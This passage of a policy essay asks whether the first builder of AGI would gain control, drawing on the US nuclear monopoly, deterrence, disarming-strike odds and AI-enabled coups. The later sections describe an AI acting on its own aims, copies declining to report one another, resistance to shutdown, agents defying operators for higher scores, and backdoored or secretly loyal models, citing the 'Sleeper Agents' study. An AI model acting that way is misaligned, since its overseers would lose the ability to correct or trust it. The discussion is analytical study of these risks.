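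*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade, though that figure is a guess. Fission was public knowledge and British scientists had already concluded that a bomb was possible, so another government might have built one in the 1940s. But spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on the project would have been harder to justify in peacetime.

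The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Intelligence officials predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Americans hurried to build their own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, realised that his fear of a Soviet first strike had been unfounded.

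The Soviet Union made such a mistake too. After both countries signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it assumed the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the United States had shut its own down. Chinese leaders could similarly misread an American AGI project, even one that was mostly for show.

The essay's examples were chosen because they were mistaken races, so they don't show how often such fears are right. China also differs from wartime Germany because its AI companies are only months behind the leaders. The commercial contest is therefore real, but the Commission claimed that China is racing to AGI, and there is much less public evidence for that.

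### What the monopoly brought

In his Genesis order, Trump called the Manhattan Project "instrumental to our victory in World War II". Japan surrendered days after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still argue about which mattered more. The US nuclear monopoly after the war is a better test of whether a decisive technology lets a country control others.

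The United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, according to figures the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982. All of them were unassembled, and 39 people needed about two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft, all based in New Mexico, could drop them. President Truman did not learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947.

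Soviet leaders did not know these numbers either, but they did not act as if they had lost. When James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, met other foreign ministers in London in September 1945, he hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next four years Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe. Polish communists rigged an election in 1947, and Czechoslovak communists seized power in February 1948.

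David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a standard history of the Soviet programme, that the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to appear to give in to threats.

Stalin did give way in some places. In August 1945 he dropped a plan to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman refused to let him occupy part of it. In 1946 he withdrew his army from northern Iran. The bomb may have influenced both decisions, but there were other causes. Iran's government, for example, had promised him an oil concession, which its parliament later rejected.

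The Berlin crisis shows both sides of Holloway's argument. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, although only the United States had atomic weapons. Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the western half for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade. He never ordered his forces to shoot the aircraft down, perhaps partly because he feared atomic war. The atomic monopoly may have limited the crisis, but it did not prevent it, and the airlift was the main reason it ended.

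American officers doubted that the bomb would win a war even if they used it. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from overrunning western Europe. The United States had shrunk its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union afterwards.

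### Two ways to make the monopoly permanent

Some Americans wanted to stop any other country from getting the bomb. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Truman never adopted such a policy. It would have meant killing huge numbers of people in a country that had recently been an ally, and American planners did not know where all the Soviet facilities were.

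In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a peaceful alternative. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect every country. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

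The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Under the Baruch Plan, Moscow would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Soviet proposal would have required Washington to give up its monopoly in return for a promise. *Are you really in a race?* cites scholars who blame a lack of American interest as well as Stalin's distrust. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

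In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have created a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened, or carried out, a first strike on any rival's nuclear programme. Or it could have used its bombs as leverage to negotiate a strong world government that alone had nuclear weapons. He notes that Russell and John von Neumann favoured the first approach, and he thinks the second, more benign one might also have had a chance of working.

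On Bostrom's reading, a country can therefore have a great advantage and choose not to use it fully. The United States did hold back, but it also faced the limits that the Harmon committee described. It probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage in 1946, when it had nine bombs. It might have gained one by building bombs much faster, though using them would have done terrible harm. Nobody tried this, so we cannot know whether it would have worked.

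### How long the leaders thought they had

Groves expected the monopoly to last for up to 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science for the government, had warned in 1944 that another country might catch up in three or four. Bush and Conant were right, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

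Groves knew more about building the bomb than almost anyone, but he underestimated Soviet industry and thought Moscow would struggle to find enough uranium. The Soviets found it in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. They also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of that design.

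*Are you really in a race?* attributes the Soviet Union's speed to this espionage. Holloway thinks the espionage saved only a year or two, and that the supply of uranium did more to determine the pace. Without spies, the monopoly might therefore have lasted five or six years instead of four. The bombing of Hiroshima also helped the Soviets by proving that an atomic bomb would work, which no security system could have hidden.

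A follower that stole an AI model's weights would have a finished product. Fuchs's drawings gave Soviet engineers only instructions, and they still had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium.

### Where the comparison fails

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, but not all of the differences make AI less powerful than the bomb.

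| | Atomic bomb, 1941–49 | AGI, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One kind of weapon | Nearly any mental work |
| Builders | The US Army, through contractors | Private companies with customers |
| Proof of success | An explosion | Benchmarks and disputed definitions |
| Scarcest inputs | Uranium and the plants to process it | Advanced chips and electricity |
| Gap to the next country | 49 months | About seven months on public models |

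A weapon with one purpose is easy to recognise and keep at home, but the owner of a general technology like AI has reasons to sell it abroad, because it is more valuable when many people use it. On the other hand, a government might find the power AI gives it easier to use than the bomb. Truman could do little with the bomb except kill a city full of people, and Stalin knew how reluctant he would be to do that over Poland. A government could use AI in smaller ways every day, such as to read a rival's messages, disable a factory or offer a poor country cheap medicine.

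The US government owned every American bomb and decided who learned about them. Today private companies own the best AI and sell access to most of it. The Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry, as Kuiken points out, but the government owned the plants those contractors built. A state project could protect secrets better and get power stations built faster, but companies need its funding less. By Furman's figures, American spending on data centres already equals 2.5 per cent of GDP, about six times the Manhattan Project's share.

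Nuclear tests also let each side see how far the other had got. In September 1949 an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and within three weeks Truman announced that the American monopoly was over. No such signal would mark the arrival of AGI, especially on the Commission's definition. This makes a lead harder to use as a threat, because a rival that does not believe it is behind has no reason to give in. A rival might also fear a breakthrough that had not happened.

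Someone who expects superintelligence can accept all this history and still say it proves little, because a superintelligence might be able to remove each of the obstacles that weakened the American monopoly. The United States had too few bombs and aircraft, did not know where all the targets were, and could not disarm the Soviet Union without a massacre. A superintelligence could design factories that produced weapons quickly, find hidden facilities in satellite images and intercepted messages, and break into control systems without killing anyone. Aschenbrenner expects an advantage of this kind, which would be far greater than Truman's.

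The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means that 1945 no longer counts as evidence that being first brings control. The argument then rests on a forecast about abilities that no AI has yet shown. The United States took about two and a half years to go from two bombs to 50, and China is only about seven months behind in AI. Being first would therefore bring control only if a superintelligence could find, design and build much faster than the Manhattan Project's successors did, or if its owner could keep the lead much longer than American companies have so far.

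The owner of an AGI would also face stronger opponents than the United States did just after the war. Stalin refused most American demands in the first four postwar years, even though he had no atomic weapons. Russia and China both have nuclear weapons now, and could use them if an American project seemed about to disarm them.

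## Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence and win a war?

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. The United States keeps weapons in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers, so an enemy would have to counter all three at once. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. An AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over these countries only if it could destroy their weapons, prevent their launch, or block them in flight.

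### Why the bigger economy no longer wins

Until nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the bomb mattered more because it removed this requirement than because of the size of its explosion. A nuclear-armed country that is losing a conventional war can still destroy the winner's cities, so a larger army and economy no longer make an invasion safe.

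Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Yet the United States and South Korea have not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and they could lose whole cities if they invaded. If Fearon is right, the United States still could not safely invade China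 even if the American economy had outgrown the rest of the world's, as in Davidson's calculations.

North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence, because nobody had invaded it in the decades between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. It already had China as an ally and could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. Russia is a clearer example. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has kept its troops out of Ukraine, largely because it fears nuclear war.

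Ukraine also shows how little nuclear deterrence covers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. They think a country that alone had AGI could win one proxy war after another. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could still defend its own territory, but it would lose a huge amount of power because it could no longer police the world. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so unless a nuclear-armed ally protected them, the leader in AI could dominate many of them without having to disarm a nuclear rival.

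### Four ways to disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines, because the ocean is vast, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. Winter-Levy expects a lot of uncertainty to remain, since a defender can jam sensors, use decoys that sound like submarines, or keep its boats close to home. An attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet nuclear force.

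Missile trucks look easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI could greatly reduce the area they need to search. But Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, notes that a defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones under cloud. A country far behind in AI could do all of this.

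A missile shield has to track and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, all within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help design lighter interceptors and tell warheads from decoys, but the attacker can usually add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Fearon suggests that a country facing a perfect shield might hide weapons on enemy territory in advance.

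**Disabling command systems.** A country whose leaders cannot send the order to fire may be unable to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI could help disable a command system, and the hardest to assess. Governments protect these systems by duplicating them and by keeping important computers off outside networks ("air-gapping"). Air-gapping can fail, as it did when Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, got into isolated computers in Iran and damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges. But Stuxnet did its damage over months, whereas a disarming attack would have to work everywhere at once.

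A country can also retaliate after its leaders are killed. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger a nuclear response if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib think more countries might build such systems if they feared AGI, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Fear of an AI capability could increase this risk even if the capability were never developed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk governments take with AI in their nuclear forces.

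**Inventing new weapons.** Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, partly because billions of tiny drones would disable an enemy's weapons. Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear arsenals may be hard targets because they are so primitive. A warhead can work without a computer, and no network connects the weapons. The drones would also have to reach submarines hundreds of feet under the sea. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence might not be able to reshape matter at will with microscopic robots. Still, it might invent something that nobody can plan to counter because nobody has thought of it.

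### The odds of destroying 200 launchers

Suppose a country has 200 missile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent on each launcher to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all.

| Success rate on each launcher | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
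|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.974% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

An AI that raised the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent would remove nine-tenths of the failures, but the attack as a whole would still fail about seven times in eight.

The attacker could fire at each launcher twice. If the two shots were independent, the chance of destroying each launcher would rise from 99 to 99.99 per cent, and the chance of destroying all of them to 98 per cent. But the shots may well not be independent. If the attacker has mistaken a dummy truck for a launcher, firing a second missile at the dummy won't help.

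The odds change if every shot can fail for the same reason. Suppose that all the shots depend on one tracking program, that the program has a 99 per cent chance of working, and that nothing else can go wrong. The chance that no launcher survives rises from 13 to 99 per cent. On average two launchers still survive, but only because there is a 1 per cent chance that all 200 do, which would be a far worse failure for the attacker than missing a few.

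The defender can have a common point of failure too. If all 200 launchers receive orders through the same network, an attacker who disables it can prevent them all from firing without finding any of them. Nuclear powers therefore use several kinds of weapon and several separate ways of sending orders.

No attacker could measure these probabilities in advance. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, and testing malware on a real nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Suppose advisers tell a president that an attack has a 95 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that their analysis is wrong and the attack will fail. The chance of success is then about 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.9), which leaves a 14 per cent chance of a failure that could mean the loss of American cities.

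Some strategists think an attack could be worthwhile without being perfect. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US government policy, say that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, made a similar point about destroying 295 of an enemy's 300 missiles, a success rate of about 98 per cent. A leader who was sure war was coming might accept that risk, but attacking in peacetime would mean choosing to risk several cities. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

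### Data that a bigger computer cannot fix

RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in a 2023 book that computers cannot be relied on to lift the "fog of war", however powerful they become. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of the book.

The data used to find missiles may be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to trust, and cannot get that theory from the same doubtful data. If only one of two trucks carries a missile and the evidence fits both equally well, more calculation will not show which one. Geist said in a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023) that you cannot make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

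The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. If each of 200 objects could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. A good program can avoid checking every combination, but for some problems of this kind, no known method stays fast as the number of objects grows. New data can rule out some combinations but also add to the work.

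In a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and Alvin Moon look more broadly at the limits that computation and physics place on superintelligence. Physical limits apply however good the program is. For example, sound takes about 17 minutes to travel 1,500 kilometres through seawater, so a microphone that far away can reveal only where a submarine was about 17 minutes earlier.

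The argument from computation is the weaker part of Geist's case. Lin notes that it applies to the worst possible battlefield, that ordinary ones may be manageable, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computation than an exact one. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that we can learn nothing practical about the limits of AI from complexity theory. Many results in complexity theory also depend on unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has produced candidate refutations of one of these, the standard Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic problems must take to solve.

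But an enemy hiding missiles will try to create the hard cases. Approximate answers are also less useful here than in most fields, because a nearly right answer may miss a submarine. Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger still, because a faster method can't supply missing facts.

AI can also help the defender hide its weapons. Lin observes that a defender knows its own weapons and can test decoys against them, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has done. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes a possible "fog-of-war machine" that would insert false images into satellite feeds, and underwater drones that would imitate missile submarines.

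### If the leader can build much faster

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a missile shield is a losing investment. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one. The country leading in AI could also afford enough radar satellites to watch the world's seas and roads. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so Pimpale thinks a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier to order.

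The price in this example falls a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold cut in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts, materials and factory work. Some of it probably would, since AI could also do the work of suppliers' engineers.

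A rival would also see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going into orbit, and would have years to respond. It might not notice that American software had become much better at analyzing images the United States already had. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a hidden improvement could create a more dangerous period than a huge construction project. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals could put up nets and dummy trucks fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine can take more than a decade.

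Lalwani says that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on deterrence. Even then, the leading country's armed forces would need time to test the new system, write plans for it and convince a president to trust it.

### A genius against a coin toss

Superior intelligence should be more useful in a war without nuclear weapons, but in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) thinks even a perfect mind would lose a significant share of the time. Suppose an army can attack through either of two valleys and its general chooses by tossing a coin. A superintelligent opponent with enough troops to guard only one valley will guard the wrong one half the time. The weaker player in chess has no such protection, because both players see the whole board.

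Over many contests, though, the better player comes out ahead. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, although it lost many of them. A disarming nuclear strike is more like a single hand, while a long conventional war gives the side with better judgement more chances to benefit from it. The superintelligence might also avoid having to guess, for example by building enough drones to guard both valleys. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly suggests that a very intelligent AI is more likely to get round the assumptions behind a theoretical limit than to break the limit itself.

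Weisiger gives the German conquest of France in 1940 as an example of a brilliant plan that could have failed. If the French and British had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes forest, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

Opponents also adapt. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger expects an army equipped with AGI to lose machines constantly, so its strength would depend on how fast factories could replace them. Fearon thinks AGI would probably favour the defender once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

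The war in Ukraine is between armies with similar technology, so it is weak evidence about how an army decades ahead of its enemy would fare. The Gulf War is closer to that case, and Iraq had no time to adapt. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and backward ones, but he expects much smaller gains against an advanced army that lacks AGI.

He also argues that winning a war does not give the winner political control, citing Afghanistan and Iraq as Mateusz does. AI propaganda might make an occupation harder, because people who suspected that every friendly message came from the enemy's AI could become more nationalistic. Even a country with a nuclear monopoly might not get its way in everyday disputes, as Truman found.

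Some occupations have succeeded. The Allies remade the governments of West Germany and Japan after 1945, and the Soviet Union controlled much of eastern Europe for four decades. Limits on money, troops and public patience constrained American occupations in this century. A ruthless government with robot police and constant surveillance would need less of all three, so past failures are weaker evidence that its occupation would fail.

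### Can anyone say what a superintelligence could not do?

Someone who expects a superintelligence can reply that all these obstacles seem insurmountable only to humans. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe up a tree because it could never have predicted ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, which makes the same point as Rendall and colleagues' gorilla example. A reader's reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post about how chaos limits prediction, adds that intelligence can make very unlikely things happen, such as a trip to the Moon. An AI might not need to predict the course of a war if it could steer it.

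Fearon calls the general form of this argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If a country isolates its command computers, proponents can reply that the AI would brainwash the officers who use them, and if the country smuggles bombs past a missile shield, that the AI would detect all smuggling. Fearon says that if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, they can no longer reason about policy. The only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

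That is a good answer to people who want their country to win the race, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who already want everyone to stop. Fearon also admits he does not know what anyone could do about an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders. The persuasion experiments described earlier found nothing close to that ability.

The chimpanzee example shows that people cannot list every method a superintelligence might use, but it does not show that every obstacle can be overcome. Humans with helicopters still cannot travel faster than light or predict next week's lottery numbers. Fearon, Geist and Winter-Levy show that breaking nuclear deterrence would take near-perfect success at several very hard tasks at once, without a full rehearsal, against an enemy with many cheap ways to interfere. This does not prove that deterrence will last, but anyone who says the first superintelligence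 will overcome it needs a reason to expect such success before rivals can respond. Pimpale comes closest to giving one, but most of that plan involves building things that rivals would see.

Nuclear deterrence also does little about some other dangers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to the US Senate based on work at RAND, lists five ways AGI could threaten security:

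- It could suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon".
- It could shift the balance of power between countries as they adopt it.
- It could help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
- It could become an independent actor outside human control.
- The race to build it could make the world less stable.

Fearon thinks the first two are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. He worries most about individuals and small groups with dangerous weapons, and to some extent about instability. He takes no position on AI as an independent actor. His argument about deterrence is least certain to apply there, because nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values. An AI beyond human control would still need power stations and chips, at least at first, but it might not care what happened to the cities of the country that built it.

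## Who would hold the advantage: the AI, its developer or its nation?

People who say that whoever builds advanced AI first will win have different winners in mind. Trump means the United States. Kokotajlo expects power to go to whoever runs one to five AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI itself would win and everyone else would lose, including its makers and their country.

Who would hold the advantage depends on who obeys whom. For the American people to win a race to superintelligence, the AI must obey the company that built it, the company must obey the government, and the government must answer to the voters. Supporters of a national race often assume all three. CNAS, for example, discusses a phase in which "one state possesses AGI" and the other does not, although private companies build the best American AI.

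### When the AI itself would win

An AI that conquered a country on somebody's orders and then handed it over would not have won anything for itself. It would hold the advantage only if it met roughly these conditions:

- It has aims that differ from its operators' aims and that last from one task to the next.
- Its copies work together, or at least do not report one another.
- People cannot switch it off, either because it runs on computers they do not control or because they can no longer manage without it.
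- It can get electricity, repairs and new chips even if people want to stop it.

People disagree most about the first condition. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that can spend weeks on a task "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when needed. That describes an obedient system, though he also discusses the danger of AI having its own aims. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident showed that AI agents can already act against their operators' wishes, but those agents seem to have been trying to get a better score rather than to take power.

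An AI that met all four conditions might still not keep its advantage. If it designed a more capable successor, it would face the same problem as its human makers, because it could not be sure that the successor shared its aims.

### A president, a chief executive or a few officials

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

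The first is singular loyalty. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her. This would not require deception, since a commander-in-chief already has the right to give orders. American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and can refuse an illegal order, but a robot would refuse only if somebody had trained it to. Davidson and his co-authors add that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out, so the robots might not have to outnumber the human troops.

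The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive, or an employee with enough access, could train a system to behave normally while secretly working for them. The government might then put that system in charge of its own weapons. If the system helped to design later models, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have already done something similar on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

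The third is exclusive access. The leaders of a company or government project could keep the best AI for themselves. They would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert planners, hackers and weapons designers, while the courts, the legislature and the rest of the army had only older models.

AI could help a plot stay secret by reducing the number of people it needs. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot. If it needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only ten people are needed, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real plotters do not decide independently, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do and fear being on the losing side. Large conspiracies therefore succeed more often than this calculation suggests, but small ones are still much easier to keep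 secret.

Amodei accepts that companies like his are part of the danger. After warning about authoritarian governments, he wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. A month later he told an Indian podcast that power was becoming concentrated in a few company leaders "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). This admission is more convincing than most of what company leaders say about AI because it invites regulation of his own business.

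Competition gives some protection against a coup by an AI company. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI are as closely matched as they were in November 2026, a plotter at either company would face opponents with AI about as good. That protection would disappear if one company got far ahead. Competition also does little to protect against a coup by a president, who might be able to buy AI from every company.

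Unlike ordinary coup leaders, plotters would also have to trust an AI to seize power for them, with few people left who could check what it was doing. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed most of the obstacles to its taking over.

### What a government can do to a company

The US government has several ways to control an AI company. Congress can pass laws to license, tax or even nationalise it. Federal agencies can award or refuse it contracts. Export controls limit which foreigners may buy its products. As a last resort, the government can send police or soldiers into its buildings.

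Courts can limit a president's use of these powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back. The Chinese government is less constrained. In November 2020 it halted the initial public offering of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, ten days after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised regulators. The assumption that a company will obey its government is therefore safer in China than in the United States.

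A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested that assumption in 2026. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Anthropic's AI, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the two sides were negotiating a $200 million contract and that the Pentagon would not let a private contractor set any limits.

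Each side had a reasonable argument. Voters choose the government, not Amodei, so it is odd for his company to decide how the armed forces may use a product they have paid for. But the law may not yet forbid every dangerous use of a new technology, and Anthropic said that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products throughout the government. Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed:

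- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. She called the government's action "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports. In August she struck that designation down, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.
- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained" AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

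In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

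Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic gained control of the other. The Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic lost a customer and, it says, billions of dollars in other business. Lin's August ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the department had already moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to rival suppliers by June. Six weeks after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic released the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index.

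The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other companies sold models that were nearly as good. If Anthropic had been years ahead, the government would have had to accept its terms or use stronger powers, such as emergency laws or seizure. A large lead would therefore make a company more powerful but also more likely to lose its independence.

The dispute also shows how hard it would be to prevent AI-enabled coups. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. But officers who worry about overly constrained models will worry about these systems too, because they cannot be sure in advance that the systems will refuse only illegal orders. A company that can train refusals into a military AI can also train a secret loyalty into it. Yet an AI that obeys every order from the president has the singular loyalty that makes a coup easier. Davidson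 and his co-authors also recommend that outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful capabilities. Both measures would help, but the Pentagon would have to let people outside its chain of command inspect its weapons.

Fear of coming second could also make a government less answerable to its people. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those procedures help keep a president from using AI against domestic opponents.

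### Losing power without a winner

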